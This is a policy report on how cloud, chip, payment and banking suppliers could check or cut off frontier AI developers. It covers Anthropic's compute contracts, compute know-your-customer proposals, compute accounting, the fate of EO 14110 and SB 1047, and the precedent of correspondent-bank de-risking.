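# Cloud, Chip, Payment and Banking Companies as Informal Regulators of Frontier AI Developers

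## What AI developers buy from other companies, and how a supplier can act as a regulator

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which takes very large amounts of computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (the former xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX) are among the largest. All of them depend to some degree on infrastructure providers, the other private companies that supply specialised chips, data centres, bank accounts, card payment processing and credit. They need credit because they build ahead of their income. A developer that lost one of these providers could be unable to train a new model, serve its existing one or collect subscription payments.

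That dependence could give suppliers power over their customers. A cloud company could refuse to serve a developer whose safety practices it thought reckless, or a government could require it to refuse. The supplier's power depends on how many other suppliers the developer could switch to, and how quickly.

### Chips and data centres

Two of these five developers own almost none of the hardware they run on. The research group Epoch AI estimated how much computing capacity each developer was using in December 2025 in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It measured capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

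| Developer | Capacity in use (H100-equivalents) | Whose hardware |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Cloud companies', almost all of it rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Its parent company, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Cloud companies', almost all of it rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Mainly its parent company, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Its parent company, SpaceX |

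The estimates are rough (Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million), but the last column matters more than the middle one. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing capacity from cloud companies that could cut them off, whereas Google has its own data centres.

Companies that own data centres still need chips. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity by Epoch AI's count, and chips designed by Google and Amazon provide much of the rest. Switching makes is slow because software tuned for Nvidia's chips needs reworking before it runs well on Google's. Anthropic can spread its work over chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. In the IPO prospectus it filed in October 2026, it told investors that the software for doing so took "years of significant investment to build", as Forlini reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567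 billion on compute* (2026). A developer that has not made that investment has to keep using the chips its software was built for, at least for a while.

A compute provider is a company that supplies large-scale computing power. Renting machines to customers who decide what to run on them is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Epoch AI calculated that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The whole cloud market, which includes much ordinary business computing, has three big sellers and many smaller ones. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of a $168 billion market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Alibaba and Oracle had 4% each, SpaceX 3% and the specialist CoreWeave 2%.

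Long contracts and a likely shortage of spare chips make it hard for a developer to leave one of the big three cloud providers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, but most of the other 12 million were presumably already in use. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports the terms in Anthropic's prospectus. The company must spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft by May 2033, about $114.5 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. It can leave early only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. If Anthropic disliked a supplier's new conditions, it could move its work if it found capacity elsewhere, but it would still have to pay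 for the machines it had left. New capacity is also slow to arrive. A further order for Google's chips is for delivery between 2028 and 2031.

Sometimes a developer can switch suppliers very quickly. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to give Anthropic use of its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, within the month. Musk had built more capacity than users of his own chatbot, Grok, needed, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. A developer in trouble cannot count on a competitor having a spare data centre, and capacity found this way may not last. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either SpaceX or Anthropic can cancel on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares that timing with when Anthropic's later capacity is due. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either carry termination rights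 or depend on conditions such as a supplier raising the money to build, and nearly all of that spending falls after September 2027. Short-term capacity, of which Anthropic took $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, also costs significantly more than long-term capacity.

Anthropic has begun to set up its own data centres, under the name Anthropic Direct. According to Forlini, partners will still secure the land and power, manage the buildings, and lease the computing equipment to Anthropic for $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic will depend less on its competitors and more on landlords and lenders.

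### Card payments, bank accounts and credit

A developer relies on two kinds of company to charge a subscriber's card. A card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, sets the rules for card payments. A payment processor handles the payments for merchants and must follow the network's rules. Stripe, a processor, told investors that 88% of the companies on the Forbes AI 50 list, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build on its platform, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). But processors compete, and a merchant in good standing can probably switch to another within weeks.

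A merchant can change its payment processor, but it would have no substitute for Visa and Mastercard if both refused it. Stripe, Square and the digital wallets mostly draw on ordinary credit and debit cards, as Payments Dive notes, so a merchant that changes processor still depends on the same card networks. Americans bought $7.028 trillion of goods and services on Visa cards in 2025 and $2.958 trillion on Mastercard, according to the Nilson Report (2026), a trade publication. Worldwide, the Nilson Report counted 828.1 billion purchases on six networks, about 41% of them on Visa.

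How much that would hurt a developer depends on its customers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and a large business can settle an invoice by bank transfer. A developer that relied on consumer subscriptions would be hurt much more.

Bank accounts are the least concentrated layer. The United States alone has thousands of banks, and a company that loses one account can ordinarily open another in days or weeks. The danger is that many banks may refuse the same customer at once. Debanking means closing or refusing an account, especially for reasons other than the customer's own conduct or credit. One such reason could be reputation risk, the risk that a customer brings a bank bad publicity, which was formerly a factor in US bank supervision.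 Fewer banks handle cross-border payments, because a bank with no presence in a country (the respondent bank) relies on a bank there (the correspondent bank) to pay on its behalf. De-risking means dropping a whole class of customers, such as respondent banks, because telling the risky ones from the safe ones costs more than the business is worth.

AI developers get some of the large-scale credit they now need from the companies that sell them computing power. Forlini lists up to $42 billion of potential financing for Anthropic from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. According to Zinner, Amazon's money becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under their commercial agreements. Anthropic's amended prospectus warns that some of its suppliers need outside finance to buy chips, and that contracted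 capacity may arrive late or never if that finance fails. A bank that has never dealt with an AI developer could therefore hold one back by declining to lend to the firm building its data centre, and a loan of that size would take far longer to replace than a current account.

### Suppliers that are also owners and rivals

Most of the companies above have interests in their customers beyond being paid. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. According to the prospectus, they might "prioritize their own compute needs" and might learn things about Anthropic's business that help them compete with it. Nvidia has also invested in Anthropic (Fortune, 2026), and it is both a shareholder and a customer of CoreWeave. Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) describes a contract that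 obliges Nvidia, until 2032, to buy whatever capacity CoreWeave's other customers leave unused.

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry little formal power. Agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although each investor can waive its own cap. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) creates a class of non-voting stock and says that "strategic business partners" are its main holders. If Amazon or Google wanted to influence how Anthropic behaves, its supply contract would be more useful than its shares.

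Suppliers may not want to act as regulators, because a supplier that cuts off a large customer loses that customer's revenue and, if it owns shares in the customer, also loses on its investment. Cape Fear Advisors notes that one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, brought in 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue on that scale gives a supplier a strong reason to overlook a customer's faults, while a supplier that competes with its customer has a reason to find faults that are not there. Both incentives make it hard to see the supplier as a neutral judge.

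Outsiders often cannot see who depends on whom. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with filings by Anthropic's partners and counted eighteen ties of supply, investment or hosting. Both companies named the tie in only four cases. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, but its prospectus never mentions Akamai.

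### Gatekeepers and regulatory intermediaries

The idea of making one private party police another is much older than AI. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither committed nor gained from but could have prevented. The examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. A gatekeeper is somebody who can stop misconduct by withholding something the wrongdoer needs. A listed company needs an accountant's signature before it publishes its annual report, so an accountant who refuses to sign can stop a false report without arresting or suing anybody. The number of suppliers matters a great deal, because the method fails if the wrongdoer can get the signature from another accountant or do without it.

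Political scientists Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017) later described the same arrangement in more general terms in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*. They added an intermediary to the two parties usually associated with regulation, one that makes rules and one that obeys them. The regulator (R) works through the intermediary (I) to change the behaviour of the target (T). When a government requires an airline to check passengers' identities and turn some of them away, the government is R, the airline is I and the passenger is T. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used airlines and banks as precedents when they proposed that compute providers secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules.

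Regulators enlist intermediaries to supply what they lack themselves, which may be staff on the spot, expert knowledge, or a reputation that the target respects. Abbott and Levi-Faur also list independence from the target, which a cloud company that owns part of its customer does not obviously have. In a follow-up, *Enriching the RIT framework*, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal stress how much depends on who selects the intermediary, and how. Amazon and Visa are in a position to supervise AI because of what they sell, not because anyone selected them to do it.

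Strictly, a regulatory intermediary acts in conjunction with a regulator, so the term excludes a cloud company that drops a customer entirely on its own initiative. The customer loses the same service either way, however, so it is simpler to apply the term to any private party that monitors or enforces rules on others, whether on a regulator's behalf or in place of one. The main worry in both cases is that these parties are unaccountable. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, studied laws that make companies inspect and punish the firms they deal with, and warned that a badly designed scheme creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority".

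### How a supplier comes to restrict a customer

A pub landlord might turn a man away for several reasons. The landlord may think the man is trouble. A police sergeant may have come in that morning, said the man was not welcome in the town, and mentioned that the pub's licence is up for renewal in the spring. Or the man may be sixteen, and the law forbids the sale. He is refused a drink in every case, but his complaint, and the person it is against, are different in each.

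A supplier may refuse to serve an AI developer on its own judgement, because the law requires it, or under informal pressure from an official. When a supplier uses its own judgement, it usually invokes a term in the contract, and the developer's dispute is with the supplier. When the law requires the refusal, the developer can read the rule and challenge it in court or lobby to change it. Officials apply informal pressure, which lawyers call jawboning, when they try to make a private company act against somebody else without using a legal power to order it. From outside, the resulting refusal may look exactly like a free commercial choice. The pressure is hard to prove because the official can say it was only advice, and the company, which has to deal with the official afterwards, can say the decision was its own.

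Restrictions also differ in severity. The mildest is a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which establishes who the customer is and what it will use the service for. Next, a supplier may keep records of use or attach conditions, such as a ban on certain uses or a right to inspect. It may also throttle the service, giving the customer less capacity or slower access. Beyond that, it can decline new orders, suspend an account or terminate it. A developer can tolerate a KYC check and can probably work around throttling for a time. Termination by its main compute provider might take its products offline the same day, and a later apology would not bring back the customers it had lost. Severe measures therefore need better evidence and more warning than mild ones.

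### Six questions to ask of any cut-off

Whether a restriction was sensible regulation or an abuse depends on the details of the case, and six questions cover most of them.

1. Who decides? It may be a junior compliance officer, a chief executive who runs a competing business, or an official who never appears in the correspondence.
2. By what standard? A customer can comply with a published rule. It can only guess at a clause that lets the supplier refuse anyone it considers harmful.
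3. How accurately does the supplier tell dangerous customers from harmless ones?
4. With what notice and appeal? This covers whether the customer learns the reason, has time to answer it, and gets a hearing from somebody other than the person who made the decision.
5. Can the customer go elsewhere? If it can do so easily, the restriction protects nobody from a dangerous customer, though it also does little harm to an innocent one. If it cannot, both effects are large.
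6. Who pays for mistakes? A supplier that faces a heavy penalty for serving the wrong customer, and none for refusing the right one, will refuse too many.

A rule about which customers to serve can be inaccurate in two ways. It is over-inclusive if it cuts off customers who pose no danger, as when a car-hire firm refuses every driver under 25, many of whom are careful. It is under-inclusive if it lets a supplier keep serving customers who do pose a danger, as when a shop asks teenagers for proof of age before selling them fireworks but sells them to a drunk 40-year-old. A crude rule can easily make both errors at once, and tightening it to reduce one tends to worsen the other.

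Even an accurate supplier can leave an accountability gap, in which nobody has to give the restricted party reasons, hear its appeal or answer for a mistake. Suppose a landlord rejects a tenant because of a poor score from a screening agency. The landlord says the score came from the agency, and the agency says it only supplies scores and landlords make the decisions. If the score belonged to another person with the same name, the tenant may never find anyone responsible for correcting it.

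## The proposal that cloud companies check and cut off AI developers

Rules for frontier AI mostly depend on developers reporting on themselves. If a law requires a developer to notify the government before training a very large model and the developer doesn't, the government may have no easy way to find out. But training such a model takes tens of thousands of chips, and a company that rents out chips knows who is using them because it bills them. For this reason, Heim and colleagues proposed in March 2024 that governments legally require compute providers to check on AI developers and, if necessary, cut them off.

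The scheme was meant to back up rules on developers rather than replace them. Few companies can host a frontier training run, and each usually serves several developers, so a regulator could monitor much of the industry through them. Chip rentals are also easier to control than chip sales. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that a government cannot recall a chip once it has gone abroad, whereas a cloud company can end a rental at any time.

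### Four jobs for a compute provider

Security is the role for cloud companies that developers have least reason to resist. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the model. Cloud companies already use guards, firewalls and access controls. Heim and colleagues judged that these would probably stop opportunistic thieves if the developer also took precautions, but would almost certainly not stop state-backed hackers. They suggested higher security standards for any provider able to host frontier training.

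Providers also already record who used which machines and for how long, so that they can bill customers. Under the proposal, they would keep these records for regulatory purposes too. After an accident, investigators could use them to trace a model back to the company that trained it. Governments could also collect anonymous totals to see how fast AI development was growing. More detailed records could stay with the provider unless an investigation or court case required them.

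Verification means comparing what a customer says it did with how it actually used the provider's machines. Suppose a law requires developers to report any training run above a certain size, and a developer that has used a large amount of computing power says it trained several models too small to report. The provider would check whether the pattern of use matches that claim and refer the case to the regulator if it does not. Random checks might be enough for less risky work, with continuous monitoring for the rest. A provider could also withhold computing power until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

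Enforcement is the most drastic of the four. Heim and colleagues give three main examples:

- refusing computing power to a developer that lacks a required licence
- declining to run a model that is unlicensed or breaks the rules
- disabling an AI system that is out of control, such as one that spreads from computer to computer like a worm

They also suggest milder steps, including slowing a customer's access, reducing its capacity, fining it or stopping one task while an investigation goes on.

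According to the paper, only refusing to serve an unlicensed developer was practical at the time of publication. Cloud companies can easily shut off an account and already do so. But they could not identify a particular model, or detect that one was behaving dangerously, without looking at the customer's code or data. A provider worried about one model might therefore have to shut down much more than that model.

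The paper also conflates enforcing the government's rules with enforcing a provider's own terms of service, which Heim and colleagues suggest expanding to cover AI safety. In a licensing scheme, the provider looks up a decision that a regulator has already made, whereas under its own terms it writes the rule, decides who has broken it and imposes the penalty. The paper welcomes this as a sign of "commitment to ethical standards", which seems too generous because Google, Amazon and Microsoft compete with the developers they would be judging.

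The paper says little about fairness to the developer. It mentions "a process for appeal and corrective action" in passing, as part of a future government scheme, and leaves the details open. It also defers the formal rules on when a developer may have computing power, and the division of authority between government and industry. Until these matters are settled, a developer cannot know who would decide to cut it off or by what standard.

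### What a provider can see without reading customer code

Heim and colleagues studied cloud providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers to find out what information they hold. Providers collect most of the relevant information through billing and maintenance.

| Information | What it helps to establish | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Often |
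| Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power consumption and traffic between machines | What kind of task is running, and how large it is | Yes, but the task runs less efficiently |
| Activity of individual chips and their memory, which only some providers record | The same, in finer detail | Yes, but the task runs less efficiently |
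| Code, training data, test results | What the model is and how the developer has treated it | Providers do not normally see it |

The middle rows allow what the paper calls workload classification, or working out what kind of task a customer is running. Training and large-scale use both need many chips, but they differ in chip activity and network traffic. In a frontier training run of 2024, tens of thousands of chips would work at a fairly constant rate for weeks, exchange data with each other in regular patterns, and send little to the outside world. A model in use answers requests from the internet all day. A provider can therefore often tell the two apart without opening the customer's files.

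It is less clear how reliably it could do so. Researchers used records of more than 3,000 tasks from an MIT computing cluster to build classifiers that identified which of ten types of AI model a task involved, with 95% accuracy. But Heim and colleagues note that researchers in such studies mostly ran the tasks themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool them. Even a 5% error rate may be too high. For example, if a provider hosted 1,000 large tasks, including 20 frontier training runs, and its classifier erred 5% of the time in both directions, it would catch 19 of the 20 runs but also flag 49 harmless tasks. Most of its reports to the government would therefore be wrong.

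A provider could do much better by checking only the few customers with enough chips to train a frontier model, asking them what they are doing, and looking into the doubtful cases. Heim and colleagues recommend roughly this procedure. They also warn that the traces will change as training methods change. Reinforcement learning is probably an example, because the model produces large numbers of answers during training and learns from the ones that score well, so part of the run looks rather like ordinary use.

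A provider's electricity and network records don't show whether a developer has been careful. The provider cannot see which data went into a model, or whether the developer tested it for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A developer that ran every safety evaluation and one that skipped them all could have almost identical records. If a provider cut off customers based on those records alone, it could select only by size, so it would cut off careful developers along with careless ones and keep serving anyone whose dangerous model was small.

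Letting providers read the code and data would solve this, but Heim and colleagues reject it because cloud companies promise not to look unless the law compels them or the system needs repair, and because the material is among the most valuable an AI company owns. Heim and colleagues put more hope in confidential computing, which uses a sealed area of a chip that even the machine's owner cannot look into. Software there could confirm that a developer ran a particular safety test and got a particular result, without revealing anything else. Nvidia's H100 chip has such an area, but in 2024 nobody had fully tried out this use of it under commercial conditions. Even if it worked perfectly, it would confirm only that the developer ran the test and got that result. Somebody would still have to decide which tests a developer must run and what counts as passing, and a cloud company is not an obvious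 choice for that.

### Counting the operations in a training run

Providers are better at measuring size. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. The unit is the operation, a single addition or multiplication, and an estimate needs four numbers:

operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data. The provider can get the other three numbers from the invoice and the chip's specifications.

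One example in the paper is 60,000 H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. Each chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format commonly used for training, and 90 days is 7,776,000 seconds.

60,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations. By this estimate, the run is about 60% over that threshold. Heim and colleagues estimate that the same run would roughly reach it, so two reasonable estimates can differ by half or more.

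Utilisation is the least certain part of this estimate because the invoice doesn't show it. If the chips had run at only 20% utilisation, the total would be 0.93 × 10²⁶ and the developer would have had nothing to report, but the invoice would be the same. A provider has to take measurements to find out the actual utilisation. It can read the counters built into the chips, if it has access to them, or estimate the work done from the power consumed, though power does not rise in strict proportion to work.

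The invoice does set an upper limit on the computing power a customer used, since the customer cannot have used more than it rented. But that limit may be far higher than the amount used to train any one model. Egan and Heim note that developers experiment and start again, so a whole project may use two to four times as much computing power as the final training run. A customer that used 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in total may have trained its final model with only 0.4 to 0.8 × 10²⁶.

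A provider also learns the total only as it builds up, so Egan and Heim suggest early warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. In the example above, those warnings would come on days 29 and 46, and the run would cross the threshold on day 57. In practice, a provider would usually know long before then, because customers arrange rentals of 60,000 chips through its sales department.

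A fixed compute threshold quickly becomes outdated. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using computing capacity equal to about 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. A single training run using all of that capacity at 34% utilisation would have passed 10²⁶ operations in about three days. That threshold still separates the big developers from everybody else, but crossing it is no longer unusual.

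### The know-your-customer scheme

Counting operations is of little use if the provider does not know who the customer is. Egan and Heim based their know-your-customer scheme, published in October 2023, on banking rules. American banks have to identify their customers, find out who ultimately owns the companies that open accounts, examine riskier customers more closely, watch for changes and report anything suspicious to the Treasury. Egan and Heim wanted the Commerce Department to run a similar scheme for anyone renting computing power on the scale then needed for a frontier model. They suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which had cost an estimated $50 million to train.

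A customer placing an order of that size would give the provider its incorporation papers, the names of its directors and the identities of its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls the company or holds at least 25% of it. It would also say in general terms what it wanted the machines for. The provider would check the documents against government registers and monitor usage for signs that a customer that said it was running a model was training one. If the customer matched a profile the government had marked as high-risk, the provider would report it to the government, which could then order the provider to suspend or end the service.

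Some of the suggested warning signs are narrow, such as being on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign companies and institutions. Others would flag many people who have done nothing wrong. One is a senior manager's current affiliation with a research institution in a "country of concern", which many scientists have. Another is a request for much more computing power than today's leading models usually need. Each generation of models has needed much more than the last, so the leading developers would tend to be flagged whenever they started a new one.

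Egan and Heim acknowledge that the banking rules worked badly at first. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and banks largely ignored them. After the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, reports rose sharply, and so did evasion. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers began splitting their money into smaller deposits, which is known as structuring. By 2022 American financial institutions were spending an estimated $40.7 billion a year to comply with financial-crime rules.

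Egan and Heim conclude that regulators should be willing to impose serious penalties on providers that deliberately break the rules. Such penalties would probably make providers take the rules seriously. They would also make it much riskier to serve a doubtful customer than to turn away a good one, an imbalance that later led banks to stop serving the banks of entire countries. A cloud company might be slower to drop a customer worth billions of dollars a year, but quicker to drop a small foreign start-up.

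### Privacy, competition, evasion and relocation

Both papers discuss what could go wrong. Privacy looks manageable as long as the scheme stays small, because it would cover only a few large companies, which have less legal protection for their data than individuals do, and the basic records already exist. But the more a regulator wants to know, the closer providers come to reading confidential material. Foreign customers also worry that the US government might use the scheme to spy on them. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the government used foreign-intelligence powers to access at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

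Egan and Heim expect the cost to be low because only a few rich cloud companies and their largest customers would have to comply. Heim and colleagues, however, warn that the rules could keep smaller cloud companies out of the market and strengthen the big ones. They also worry that a provider with a financial stake in its customer might help it file false reports. To address this, they suggest outside inspections, a whistleblower scheme, licences for providers and perhaps limits on such partnerships.

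If a developer uses its own company's machines, there is no outside provider to check it. Both papers propose covering in-house computing, so that a company could not avoid the rules by saying it has no customers. But a company such as Google would then be checking itself, and self-reporting is the problem the scheme was meant to solve. Of the five largest developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their capacity, so the scheme would add an independent check only for them.

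A developer would probably try to evade the checks by structuring, which means splitting a training run among several providers so that none of them sees the whole. Heim and colleagues think this would be difficult. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much computing power as the previous one. If the threshold sits just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to hide the next one, and not many more than ten can supply machines on the necessary scale. Providers could also monitor how fast a customer is computing, which might reveal the run before the total amount of computing did.

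The argument is weaker for a training run only slightly above the threshold, because a developer could split it between two or three providers. Using several providers would not look unusual, since Anthropic already buys computing power from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and SpaceX for ordinary commercial reasons. To detect the split, providers would have to share information about their customers, and American antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors. Egan and Heim ask the government to publish guidance on this, and note that it has already said companies may share information about cyberattacks.

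American companies own most of the world's large data centres, so US rules would apply widely at first, but customers that disliked them could eventually move to foreign providers. The United States would then lose both their business and the ability to see what they were doing. The riskiest projects would have the strongest reason to leave. Both papers therefore propose an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets anti-money-laundering standards for banks. Countries that refused to join might find it harder to buy American chips, but Heim and colleagues admit that this threat could damage the US chip industry, and it works only while nobody else makes chips as good.

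Egan and Heim acknowledge that some small specialised models already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons. Even with better enforcement, a threshold set for frontier models would miss these models, and lowering it enough to catch them would overwhelm the government with reports about harmless work.

### What became law

Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models, but the rule never got past a draft. The order also told owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s, to report the clusters' locations.

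In January 2024 the department proposed a rule to carry this out. Cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small. If the government found a pattern of malicious cyber activity, it could also have made them restrict or close accounts, or stop serving a whole country. Heim and colleagues noted that the scheme did not require providers to stop training runs for models that might later be misused, and that it did not cover customers in the United States.

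President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, which ended the instruction to report on AI training. The identity checks could still have gone ahead, because they had a separate basis in an order on cyberattacks that Trump had signed in January 2021. But the Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final rule, and a proposed rule is not binding. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the department returned to the subject through export law in November 2026, with a rule on chip sales to third-party data centres in other countries.

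California came closer to a law for domestic customers. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large AI models. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. When a customer used enough computing capacity to train such a model, the operator of any computing cluster above the same 10²⁰ threshold would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train one. The operator would have had to keep these records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request.

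The operator would also have had to be able to promptly shut down all the machines a customer was using to train or run its models. The bill did not specify when to do so, so the decision would have depended on the contract, a court or the company's own judgement. The bill gave the developer no right to notice or a hearing beforehand. The fines for operators were modest, at up to $50,000 for a first violation and no more than $10 million for a related series of violations, so operators would have had little reason to turn away customers for fear of them.

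Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That objection applies to any test based on computing power, including those in both papers' proposals. A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a plan for a public computing cluster, but it dropped the duties on cluster operators, including the requirement for a shutdown switch.

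Congress was considering three larger bills by December 2026, and none of them seems to revive those duties. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines 22 terms, including three sizes of AI developer and the independent organisations that would inspect the largest, but it does not define compute providers or cluster operators. The bill counts the original training, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a cloud company that hosted only one stage could not tell from its own records whether a model was covered. The bill would let the government raise the threshold by regulation, but not lower it. Egan and Heim had wanted one that could move either way, since better methods may make it possible to train a dangerous model with less computing power.

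Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, has since revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The comparison describes duties for developers and roles for independent or government evaluators, but none for cloud companies.

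Two of the bills could still make it easier for cloud companies to check AI developers, if Congress ever gave them that job. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and a cloud company could ask to see that approval without having to judge the model's safety itself. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models", which presumably include computing power. To enforce such a limit, officials would need to know how much computing power each developer was using, and cloud companies already measure most of that use.

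## How banks dropped whole countries' banks to avoid penalties

Egan and Heim took their know-your-customer scheme from banking, where governments have long held banks responsible for their customers' crimes. In the early 2010s, US authorities began to fine banks heavily for handling money they should have refused. Large international banks responded by checking customers more carefully and dropping some of them. Many of those dropped were smaller banks in poorer countries, whose accounts earned too little to be worth the risk.

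### How a payment crosses a border

Suppose a shop in Chicago buys $20,000 worth of chairs from a furniture maker in Sarajevo. The shop's bank has never dealt with the furniture maker's bank, which has no branch in the United States. But the Sarajevo bank keeps a dollar account at a large bank in New York, so the New York bank is its correspondent and the Sarajevo bank is the respondent. The payment takes three steps:

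1. The Chicago bank takes $20,000 from the shop's account and sends it to the New York bank through the ordinary American payment system, with a message naming the furniture maker and its bank.
2. The New York bank adds $20,000 to the Sarajevo bank's dollar account and reports this over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments.
3. The Sarajevo bank credits the furniture maker, probably in local currency.

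Each bank checks the payment against sanctions lists and looks for signs of money laundering. Smets (2025), in *Cross-border payments*, attributed some of the cost and delay of sending money abroad to this repeated checking. The New York bank struggles to do its share because it has never met the furniture maker and has to trust the Sarajevo bank to know whether the chairs exist. Yet if the chairs are fictitious and the money is a bribe, US prosecutors can easily target the New York bank. A cloud company that can see a customer's power consumption but not its code would have much the same problem.

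Correspondents also help with letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay an exporter once documents show that the goods have been shipped. Exporters use them when they don't trust a distant buyer to pay. Few banks offer this service on a large scale. The five largest US banks hold 92% of the country's trade finance claims (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, *Broken Relationships*, 2023).

If the New York bank closes the account, the Sarajevo bank can look for another American correspondent. If it can't find one, it can send its dollar payments through a bank elsewhere, such as Vienna, that still has an account in New York. The money would still arrive, but a fourth bank would have to check the payment and would charge a fee.

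### The fines of 2014 and the retreat that followed

Governments have written laws against financial crime in international payments since the 1970s, but for decades they enforced them weakly. In December 2012, US authorities fined HSBC a then-record $1.9 billion for money laundering. In June 2014, they fined the French bank BNP Paribas $8.9 billion for breaking US sanctions on Sudan, Cuba and Iran. BNP Paribas had set aside only $1.1 billion for its legal costs. That year, the Department of Justice also announced that US courts could try cases over any transaction in the world that threatened the integrity of the US financial system.

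Other banks took the fine as a sign of how regulators would treat money laundering in general, though it had little to do with small banks in the Balkans or Central Asia. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) found that US fines of this kind peaked at $15 billion in 2014. It also cites an estimate that a company punished for financial misconduct loses over seven times as much from lower sales and higher borrowing costs as from the fine itself. A bank could avoid both the fine and these losses by not serving customers who might expose it to penalties.

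The usual measure of the retreat comes from SWIFT's records. In *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, Rice, von Peter and Boar (2020) counted the banks that exchanged payment messages on each route from one country to another. A bank active on ten routes counts ten times, so the count can fall by a quarter without a quarter of all correspondents leaving the business. The number fell by 15.5% between 2011 and the end of 2017, and by 23% for payments in dollars, according to ABA Banking Journal's report on figures from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial policymakers. By 2020 the total fall was about 25%, according to the World Council of Credit Unions (WOCCU). The decline has slowed since then, but the network was still smaller in 2025 than before 2014, according to Trade Treasury Payments' *Engineering resilience*.

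The number of payments rose over the same period, so there was no worldwide shortage of ways to send money. Part of the rise may only reflect longer payment chains, because a payment that passes through four banks generates more messages than one that passes through three. *Financial Stability Board Echoes CGD Finding on Decline in Correspondent Banking* (Woodsome, 2017) reports that the FSB thought chains had probably grown longer.

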